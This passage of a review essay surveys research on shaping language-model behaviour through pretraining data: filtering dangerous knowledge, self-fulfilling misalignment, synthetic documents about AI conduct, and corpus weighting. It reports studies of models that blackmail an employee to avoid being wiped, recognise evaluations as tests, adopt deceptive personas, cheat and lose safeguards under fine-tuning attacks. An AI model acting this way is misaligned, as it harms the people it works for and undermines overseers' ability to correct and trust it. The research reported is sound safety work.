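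Introducing the verdicts in pretraining worked better than introducing them only in post-training. The model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when the verdicts came only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and the model from *Safety Pretraining* each complied with more than 75%.

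That 7% rate depends on the developer controlling how customers fine-tune and use the model. To protect the model, Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with a verdict. When they removed both protections, the rate rose to 79.5%. Without them, even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% to 20.75%. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove both, so the method mainly suits companies that keep their models on their own servers.

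### Dangerous knowledge

Removing text has worked much better for keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a technical list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict filter sent some of these documents to a classifier and kept those classified as ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

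The main test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on it, so they removed the items that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had their models rate each answer without seeing the other options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

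The filtered models' ignorance also lasted. The team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training protection. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training protection but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

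Filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which is a serious gap for models that can search the web. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, reduced this problem. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The models were also weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions are poor evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack.

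Removing a whole document discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token in context, since "virus" may be a term from medicine or computer security. They then either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

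Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. They measured this by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained on text with blanks, it was less than 1/7,000 of the compute the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no detectable loss in other subjects. Recovering the lost ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then been put through a leading unlearning method.

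A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has never studied. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model with blanks refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, and that this is enough for it to refuse. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted the model to discuss neurology but not infectious disease could not rely on this method.

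### Why facts are easier to remove than attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with filtering to its poor results in *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They also ran their own fine-tuning attacks on the *Safety Pretraining* models, and the filtered versions did not consistently resist them better than the unfiltered ones. The researchers speculate that filtering works better on scientific knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, than on a propensity such as going along with a harmful request, which needs no precise knowledge.

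A rough calculation shows why a filter's effect depends on how many documents it targets. Suppose a corpus has 3 billion documents, of which 200 explain some dangerous procedure and 30 million (1%) condone cruelty in some way. A filter that catches 99% of its target leaves two documents about the procedure and 300,000 that condone cruelty. The model may never learn the procedure from two documents, but 300,000 are enough for it to learn to condone cruelty. The clean model in the 4chan experiment is consistent with this. Its training corpus had no 4chan text and had been through a word filter, but the model still scored 41.4 for toxicity on prompts that invite it.

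The effect of removing text also depends on how many answers are possible. A model that has never read a laboratory protocol is very unlikely to guess it, because there are countless ways to get it wrong. But when someone asks for help with a fraud, a model with no relevant examples will still either help or refuse, and its general tendency to continue text cooperatively may be enough to make it help.

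This is still a hypothesis, and not everyone shares it. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to reduce bad dispositions too, for instance by removing stories about misbehaving AI, but they tested filtering only on medicine. Nobody has yet filtered out both knowledge and attitudes in the same models with equally good classifiers.

A model can also infer removed facts from the text that remains. *Beyond Safe Data* uses a corpus that describes which drugs lead to which outcomes in an artificial world. In that world, telling a patient that a drug may cause heart failure is harmless, but naming a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure is harmful. Both statements use the same fact, but the first goes from drug to outcome and the second from outcome to drug. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the corpus, then attacked them by either writing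 the first words of the answer for them or fine-tuning them on harmless text.

| Treatment of the corpus | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful direction | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite the harmful direction as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove the harmful direction and add regular verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Models that had read only about side effects could often infer from them how to cause harm. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With the verdicts, accuracy was 75.0%.

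This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the strict filter removed nearly everything on the subject, including the harmless half. But it suggests that removal works only for facts a model cannot reconstruct from the remaining text. Larger models reconstruct more, and *Deep Ignorance* tested no model above 6.9 billion parameters. A filter that is strict enough today may have to remove more ordinary science to work on a more capable model.

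### When every document is acceptable

A filter usually judges one document or one token at a time. That makes sense if bad behaviour comes from bad text, but the same advice can be good in one situation and bad in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which every answer was appropriate in its context. One set recommended choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding livestock. Another recommended keeping and sharing research data so that others can check the results. The third factually described risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from high cliffs.

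They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from one set at a time. They then asked the models questions about people, where the same behaviour would be wrong, and had another model judge the answers. After the livestock examples, the share of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. After the research examples, the share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The effect on physical safety was smaller, especially in the two Llama models, which did badly on it before fine-tuning.

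Scores on general alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety training did not reliably help, but adding good answers from the affected subject did. Rewording the questions reduced the effect without removing it, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words.

Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training examples, and they fine-tuned finished assistants instead of pretraining new models. A pretraining corpus that contains livestock manuals will usually also contain text about hiring people, and the model could learn from the contrast. If so, covering many situations protects a model in a way that inspecting single documents does not. This is an argument for balance in the corpus linguists' sense, though nobody has tested it in pretraining.

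*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could predict the effect of training on a dataset by reading the whole dataset rather than single documents. It covered 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that training would make that failure clearly more common.

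When asked directly, leading models predicted failures no better than chance. On a test set in which half of the cases led to failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster out of simpler parts. An AI auditor reads samples of the dataset and writes a report. A model uses the report to score how consistently the data push towards a given failure and how broadly they push towards bad behaviour. A statistical formula combines these scores with how common the failure is in general and how prone the model was to it before training on the dataset. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on models and datasets it had not seen before. Given one case that led to failure and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher probability of failure about 80% of the time.

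Only about 22% of the real test cases led to failure, so false alarms would be common in practice. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.22\times0.697}{0.22\times0.697+0.78\times0.303}\approx39\%$$

A developer who discarded every flagged dataset would throw out more good datasets than bad ones. The test was also easier than auditing a real corpus in one way, because the researchers had planted the failures in many of the datasets. The auditor sampled 100 to 200 rows from a dataset of 1,000, but a pretraining corpus has billions of documents, and the text that matters may be in only a tiny fraction of them.

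Chen and colleagues also used the auditor's findings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset of conversations. In most cases, the resulting models chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations they behaved about as well as models trained on the full dataset.

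## What happens when text about AI behaviour is removed or added

A model may learn the role of an assistant partly from the AI characters in its corpus, many of which lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that training a powerful model on essays arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

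### Why a faithful corpus might teach a poor role

The hypothesis is a problem for anyone who wants a corpus to be representative. Novels about murderous computers, news stories about misbehaving chatbots and research on how AI might deceive people are all real language use, so a faithful corpus would include them in proportion. But reporting bias affects that proportion too, because a computer that simply does what it is asked makes a dull story and is less likely to be written about.

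It is unclear how much writing about AI is negative. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand and described natural examples of well-behaved AI as rare, but many of the documents came from collections of writing on AI safety, where one would expect warnings. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* counts thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones.

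Some anecdotal evidence fits the hypothesis. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because the training data included published transcripts from that research. The article gives two other reasons why models might misbehave as people predicted. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

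AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, and critics said that such stories could cause what they warn about. The group replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Claude seems to reflect its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about the subject. The group also expects long training on hard problems to make models seek power, regardless of the fiction in their corpus. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents that described Claude as a cheat made it cheat more, but ordinary post-training mostly removed the effect.

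### Four corpora with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis on models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The four corpora differed in their text about AI.

One corpus was unfiltered. For another, the team flagged every document that mentioned terms such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The flagged documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team replaced them with repeats of other documents. The list was deliberately broad. It flagged, for example, a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course.

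For the other two corpora, the team added synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, making up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these in the style of research papers, news articles, science fiction and so on. An AI in a high-stakes situation does the right thing in about half of them and the wrong thing in the rest. The documents also explain why the AI avoided the alternative.

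The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team held out the other 1,503, which came from the textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The post-trained models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

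| Corpus | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, covered questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Documents on misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

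Removing text about AI helped, but adding synthetic documents with examples of good AI behaviour helped much more. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens, while the synthetic documents added 5 billion in pretraining and a tenth as many in midtraining. Adding text therefore changed less of the corpus than filtering did, but it made the corpus less faithful in a different way, because the added documents describe millions of events that never happened.

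### What the choices measure

A model that guesses will choose the bad option half the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is not far from guessing. Some models also favour whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, which means that a model choosing purely by position would also score 50%. If a model chooses by position on a share *b* of the questions and otherwise picks the bad option at a rate *m*, its score is

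$$0.5\,b+(1-b)\,m$$

The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of the four, which could explain part of its gap from the filtered model but is unlikely to explain all of it. With most prompt wordings, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, which corresponds to a *b* of at most 20%. If the unfiltered model had an *m* of 31%, like the filtered model, and a *b* of 20%, it would score about 35%. To reach 45%, it would need a *b* of about 74%.

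The result for misbehaving AI is weaker than it looks, since 51% is about what guessing would give and the held-out score hardly changed. A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. The team trained the finished unfiltered base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Documents about misbehaving AI raised its rate of bad choices to 73.5%, and to 67.9% on held-out questions, both well above what guessing would give. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered both rates to 1% or less.

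Post-training shrank these late effects. With the same prompt as in the table, the models scored 42.6% and 9.4% on the covered questions. By contrast, the model that had seen misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later, as in the 4chan experiment. Their results give no clear reason why late exposure would have the opposite effect.

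Ordinary open models score well on this test without the synthetic documents. With the same prompt, Olmo 2 7B chose the bad option on 7.7% of the covered questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%. Their training was different and longer, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that good scores don't require a special corpus and that the unfiltered model was a weak baseline.

### How far the effect spreads

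The documents had a fairly narrow effect. When Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality questionnaire, scores for broad traits such as extraversion barely changed. They also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation in the test. The team suggests this may be because long stories are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot generalise from a kind companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor.

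None of the corpora protected against emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned all four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every one became broadly misaligned. After the financial advice, even the model trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Harmless fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions barely changed how often the models made bad choices, with no sign of the return to pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues predict.

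The models trained with good examples scored somewhat lower on tests of ability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% for the model that had good examples throughout training, and 47% for the two versions that had them only late in training. On a test of physical common sense, the unfiltered model scored 66% and the model with good examples throughout scored 55%. Each model comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

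The main weakness is the test, in which models choose a letter in a short scenario. This is much easier than acting well over a long task, but the models were too weak for anything more realistic. The held-out questions describe new situations, but the same model wrote them in the same format, so a tested model might do well by learning which kind of option sounds responsible.

### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

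In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and left a third without either. They then trained all three copies to solve problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

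On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three made far fewer bad choices than the original models.

OpenAI then ran seven chat tests, and on five of them the models trained on good and bad examples got similar scores. The model with good examples was less prone to blackmail, while the model with bad examples did better on a benchmark that includes concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that can encourage cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

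OpenAI suggests that any document about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, however the AI in it behaves. The models might also have become better at recognising tests, which the experiment did not check. Either explanation would count against the idea that models simply copy the AI characters in their corpus.

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
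|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Small models, most of them pretrained for the experiment | A more capable model, already pretrained |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens mixed into the corpus, or 500 million added late | 340 million tokens with no other text mixed in |
| Later training | Example conversations and pairs of answers, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning on problems, with no safety training |
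| Tests | A choice between two options | The same choices after reasoning, plus chat and agent tasks |

Quantity alone probably does not explain the different results, because 500 million tokens were enough for the largest effects in the smaller base models. The later training and the tests seem more important. Tice and colleagues, the only ones to test removal, show that changing the text about AI changes a small model's choices. Their experiment cannot show whether those choices predict conduct in realistic tasks. OpenAI tested this and found little sign that they do. But OpenAI left out safety training, so its result is weak evidence about using documents together with safety training, as Tice and colleagues recommend.

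### Documents about a desired character

Anthropic reports more success with documents about its own model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about this constitution and on stories in which an AI acts in line with it.

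In one test, a model manages a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to how AI behaves in its pretraining text. In a related test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. That fits the hypothesis, since safety training would have been tied to the character called Claude.

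The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's aimed at solving problems. The two results are compatible if documents about good conduct help later training with the same aim but have little influence on training with an unrelated aim.

Stories also did better here than in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Many of Anthropic's stories describe what the AI character is thinking, why it acts as it does, and how it handles criticism or a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic is unsure whether these details matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well.

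The baseline for the simpler story experiment was not trained on the documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depicting good behaviour from the effect of training on more text about AI. Stories about badly behaved or unremarkable AI would be the obvious control, since OpenAI found that documents about bad behaviour sometimes improved scores too.

Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by training on conversations rather than documents. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that tempted it to. Training on examples where an AI resists similar temptations lowered this only to 15%, but examples with better reasoning about ethics lowered it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma lowered it to about 1%, with only three million tokens. This supports AI Futures Project's view that post-training is very influential.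 It may also matter for choosing a corpus, since a passage where the customer explains why she returned the extra change could be more useful than several that only report that she did.

Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded it.

### When later training points the other way

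In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later examples override such documents, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit.

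The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice of crew. In new cases where they lead to different choices, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples.

Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive was enough to undo this. The charter model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation, so a developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

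The reversal is less surprising given the training data. After the replacement, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 98% of them, so a model can lower its loss by switching to the cheapest-crew rule. But real post-training data also contain mistakes and mixed motives, so the result is still a reason not to rely on documents alone.

Documents also gave limited help with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning included full-strength charter examples for five clauses, the largest model followed two other clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about them, and 19% if it had not. A model with 27 billion parameters followed them 37% and 26% of the time, respectively. The gains shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is discouraging for a corpus meant to teach general principles,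 since nobody can demonstrate how to apply them in every situation.

The charter is an arbitrary set of rules in an invented world, and most results come from one training run per condition. An ordinary corpus contains far more support for honesty than for a rule about ships' crews, so honesty may be harder to override. According to Baines and colleagues, another study, *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026), found benefits in several settings but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure.

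### Speaking for animals

Synthetic documents are one way to represent those who write nothing, such as animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, training one version on roughly 2,500 documents favourable to animal welfare and another on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. On 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and unfamiliar species, the document version scored 77% and the question-and-answer version 40%.

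The comparison favours the documents because they were much longer, giving the model 5.12 million tokens to learn from, against 0.19 million for the answers. The documents' advantage also faded with ordinary instruction training. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant. The researchers note that this conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that the effect persisted. They suspect the result depends on whether the documents come before or after a model first learns to follow instructions.

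Some of the concern for animals seemed to extend to people. The model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, even after instruction training. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. This is consistent with the idea that text about a model's own role influences it unusually strongly.

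But the animals still had no say. The researchers decided what concern for animals means, wrote the prompts for the documents and helped to develop the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both generated the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. Documents written by two other models led to lower scores, which could reflect the same bias.

The template for the documents included the claim that Berkeley research had found AI systems to "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities", and named other institutions as confirming such findings. These appeals to authority made the documents more effective. But a developer who uses generated findings to teach a model compassion also teaches it falsehoods about who discovered what, which is a problem because alignment includes honesty.

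### Whether removing warnings leaves a model ignorant

A filter for text about misbehaving AI would remove serious warnings as well as stories about killer robots. In the comments under Turner's essay, one reader argues that people will want to use advanced AI to align even more advanced AI, and that the AI doing the aligning could hardly succeed without knowing how alignment fails. Another doubts that a capable model would stay ignorant of deception for long.

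Turner replies that the worry is that predicting "AI deceives" makes a model more likely to deceive, whatever it knows. The aim was never to hide the existence of deception. This reply separates knowledge from inclination, but a filter cannot separate the two because it removes the whole document.

Tice and colleagues found some support for the objection. On their personality questionnaire, the filtered base model gave more manipulative and callous answers than the unfiltered one and was closer to random guessing. They attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. But the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on the main test.

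Their results also suggest that developers can keep the warnings. Once a corpus included good examples, filtering lowered the base model's rate of bad choices from 9.2% to 4.2%, but after post-training the gap narrowed to 9.3% versus 7.3%. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they convey the risk as well as the right response. Developers could also keep the warnings by labelling them or adding context, as with other harmful text.

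The case for removing details of how developers monitor and test their models is stronger. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised some evaluations as tests less than 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought exposure to such evaluations in training was the likely cause. Westover, who works there, argues that a model without this information would have to work out how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Filters also remove specific facts like these more successfully than they remove attitudes. A developer who needed an AI to monitor other AIs could train a separate model on the full text.

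None of this requires people to stop publishing warnings. Turner added a note to the essay asking readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and AI Futures Project makes the same point about its scenarios. The ability at the centre of the objection, spotting deception by another AI, remains untested. Tice and colleagues did not check whether their filtered model was worse at it, but they have released their models, so someone else could.

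## Setting the proportions of a corpus meant for alignment

Tice and colleagues changed a small model's choices with documents that made up about 1% of its corpus. A developer who uses their method still has to decide what goes into the rest of the corpus.

*Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022) sets out an order of work for corpus linguists. They start with a research goal, describe the domain of language it concerns, and work out which part of that domain they can sample. They design the corpus only after these steps, then decide how much text it needs, collect it and document it. Corpus linguists want to measure features of language, whereas a developer wants a model to behave in a certain way. The order is still useful to developers because it puts the purpose ahead of whatever text is easiest to download.

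Suppose a developer follows these steps to build a corpus of one trillion tokens. The sizes and shares of the strata are invented for illustration.

### Purpose and strata

The developer wants an English base model for a general assistant. The model should recognise how people talk and behave in a wide range of situations, including when they behave badly. Its training data should also include plenty of text in which people explain why they acted, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that models learn more from reasons than from bare examples. For this purpose, the corpus needs good coverage of everyday situations, but it doesn't need to match how often people hold each opinion.

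The domain is therefore the English that people speak and write in those situations. The developer can sample only a much narrower part of it, because private talk and letters are nearly absent from the web. The developer divides the available text by situation and genre, and has four trillion tokens to choose from after filtering and removing duplicates. "Explained decisions" are advice columns, ethics casebooks and published accounts of hard choices.

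| Stratum | Tokens available | Natural share | Share with a power of 0.3 | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 3,000 billion | 75% | 37.4% | 0.12 |
| Technical text and code | 700 billion | 17.5% | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Books | 200 billion | 5% | 16.6% | 0.83 |
| Forums | 98 billion | 2.45% | 13.4% | 1.4 |
| Letters and messages | 1 billion | 0.025% | 3.4% | 34 |
| Explained decisions | 0.9 billion | 0.0225% | 3.3% | 36 |
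| Recorded conversation | 0.1 billion | 0.0025% | 1.7% | 170 |

### Temperature weighting

The fourth column uses temperature weighting, a standard way to help small languages in multilingual models. Each stratum's share is proportional to its natural share *p* raised to a power *α* between 0 and 1:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

A power of 1 leaves the shares alone, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. If two strata have natural shares of 99% and 1%, a power of 0.3 raises the small one to

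$$\frac{0.01^{0.3}}{0.99^{0.3}+0.01^{0.3}}=\frac{0.251}{0.997+0.251}\approx20\%$$

Engineers usually quote the temperature, which is 1/*α*. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists five well-known multilingual models with temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33, or powers from 0.7 down to 0.3. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses a power of 0.3 for mixtures of up to 200 languages.

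Raising the sampling temperature helps the small strata but hurts the large ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared two temperatures by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Raising the temperature from 1.43 to 3.33 improved perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 for the language with the least text, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 for one of the languages with the most text.

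A bigger problem for alignment is that the formula accounts only for how much text there is. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the "natural" distribution is each language's share of the words in the dataset, which depends on what somebody collected. Explained decisions get 3.3% of the invented corpus because the developer found 0.9 billion tokens of them, not because anyone judged 3.3% to be the right amount.

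The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the text. Splitting the general web pages into two equal strata, say commercial and non-commercial, would raise their combined share from 37% to 49% without adding any text. The answer to Davies's question about whether restaurant menus deserve their own category would therefore affect the proportions.

Weighting also cannot supply a kind of text that the sources lack. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AFROSCOPE*, built a dataset for training software to recognise 640 African languages. They weighted the languages, and then the kinds of text within each language, by size raised to the power of 0.3. Material from the Bible made up 73.1% of the sentences in one of their main sources and 94.7% in another, and it still made up 53.5% of the resulting dataset.

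### How often a model can reread the same text

Conversation has the worst figure in the table, at 170 passes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the relation behind it:

$$\text{passes}=\frac{\text{share of training}\times\text{total training tokens}}{\text{unique tokens}}$$

Even 1% of a trillion tokens is 10 billion, so the model would have to be trained on the 100 million tokens of conversation 100 times.

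The standard result on repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models. One with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. After about 16 passes, further repetition added very little. Their formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much is

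$$D'=U+15\,U\left(1-e^{-R/15}\right)$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. For 100 passes over 100 million tokens, it gives about 1.6 billion. The developer would spend 10 billion tokens of training on conversation and get the benefit of 1.6 billion.

This is probably too generous, because under the formula, repetition can be useless but never harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass was worth nearly as much as new text. But in about a quarter of the cases they could compare, a model trained on its text more than once ended up worse than one trained on the same text once. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model,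 which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of model size.

These experiments repeated the whole corpus. A scarce stratum inside a large mixture can be repeated more times, because the model keeps training on new text from the other strata. In over 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that scarce text could be reused 15 to 20 times before more repetition stopped helping. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower limits of about five passes for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text.

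The size of the repeated pool may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used pools that were 2.5% to 10% of the training budget, and Sedova and colleagues also found lower limits for larger pools. The 100 million tokens of conversation are a much smaller fraction, which favours the higher limit. But Li and colleagues also found that harder-to-predict text tolerates fewer passes, with a correlation of −0.94, and casual talk is probably hard to predict. The choice of limit hardly matters for the 1% target, since even 20 passes would bring conversation to only 0.2% of the corpus.

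Too much repetition can also make a model worse on the rest of its data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training to a repeated pool and tested models on other text. At the worst setting, with slightly more than 100 repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did no better than an ordinary one trained with two-thirds of the compute. The harm was smaller when a larger pool was repeated fewer times or a tiny pool was repeated more times. For larger models, the most harmful number of repeats was lower. A stratum given 1% of training should do less damage than one given 10%, but the risk isn't worth taking just to reach a nominal percentage.

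*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) adds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, overfit more to repeated text. Mixing in similar text that the model reads only once may reduce this overfitting. Letters and conversations are the strata with the most private content, and Chung and colleagues warn that excessive repetition makes a model more likely to memorise such content.

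Chung and colleagues recommend capping the number of passes over each language's text. Their method starts with the smallest language and gives each one an equal share of the remaining budget, or as much as it can fill without exceeding the cap if that is less. It beat temperature weighting in their tests, but *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* reports that the same method, with a cap of six, did worse than both temperature settings in all seven languages. A cap limits repetition, but it doesn't require dividing the rest of the budget equally, and the developer in the example has no reason to give code and forums equal shares. With a cap of four passes and no new text, conversation gets 0.04% of the corpus, explained decisions 0.36% and letters 0.4%.

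### Experiments on register and topic

The large strata don't have this problem, so the developer can choose their shares more freely. Two sets of experiments tested such choices, one using the linguists' categories.

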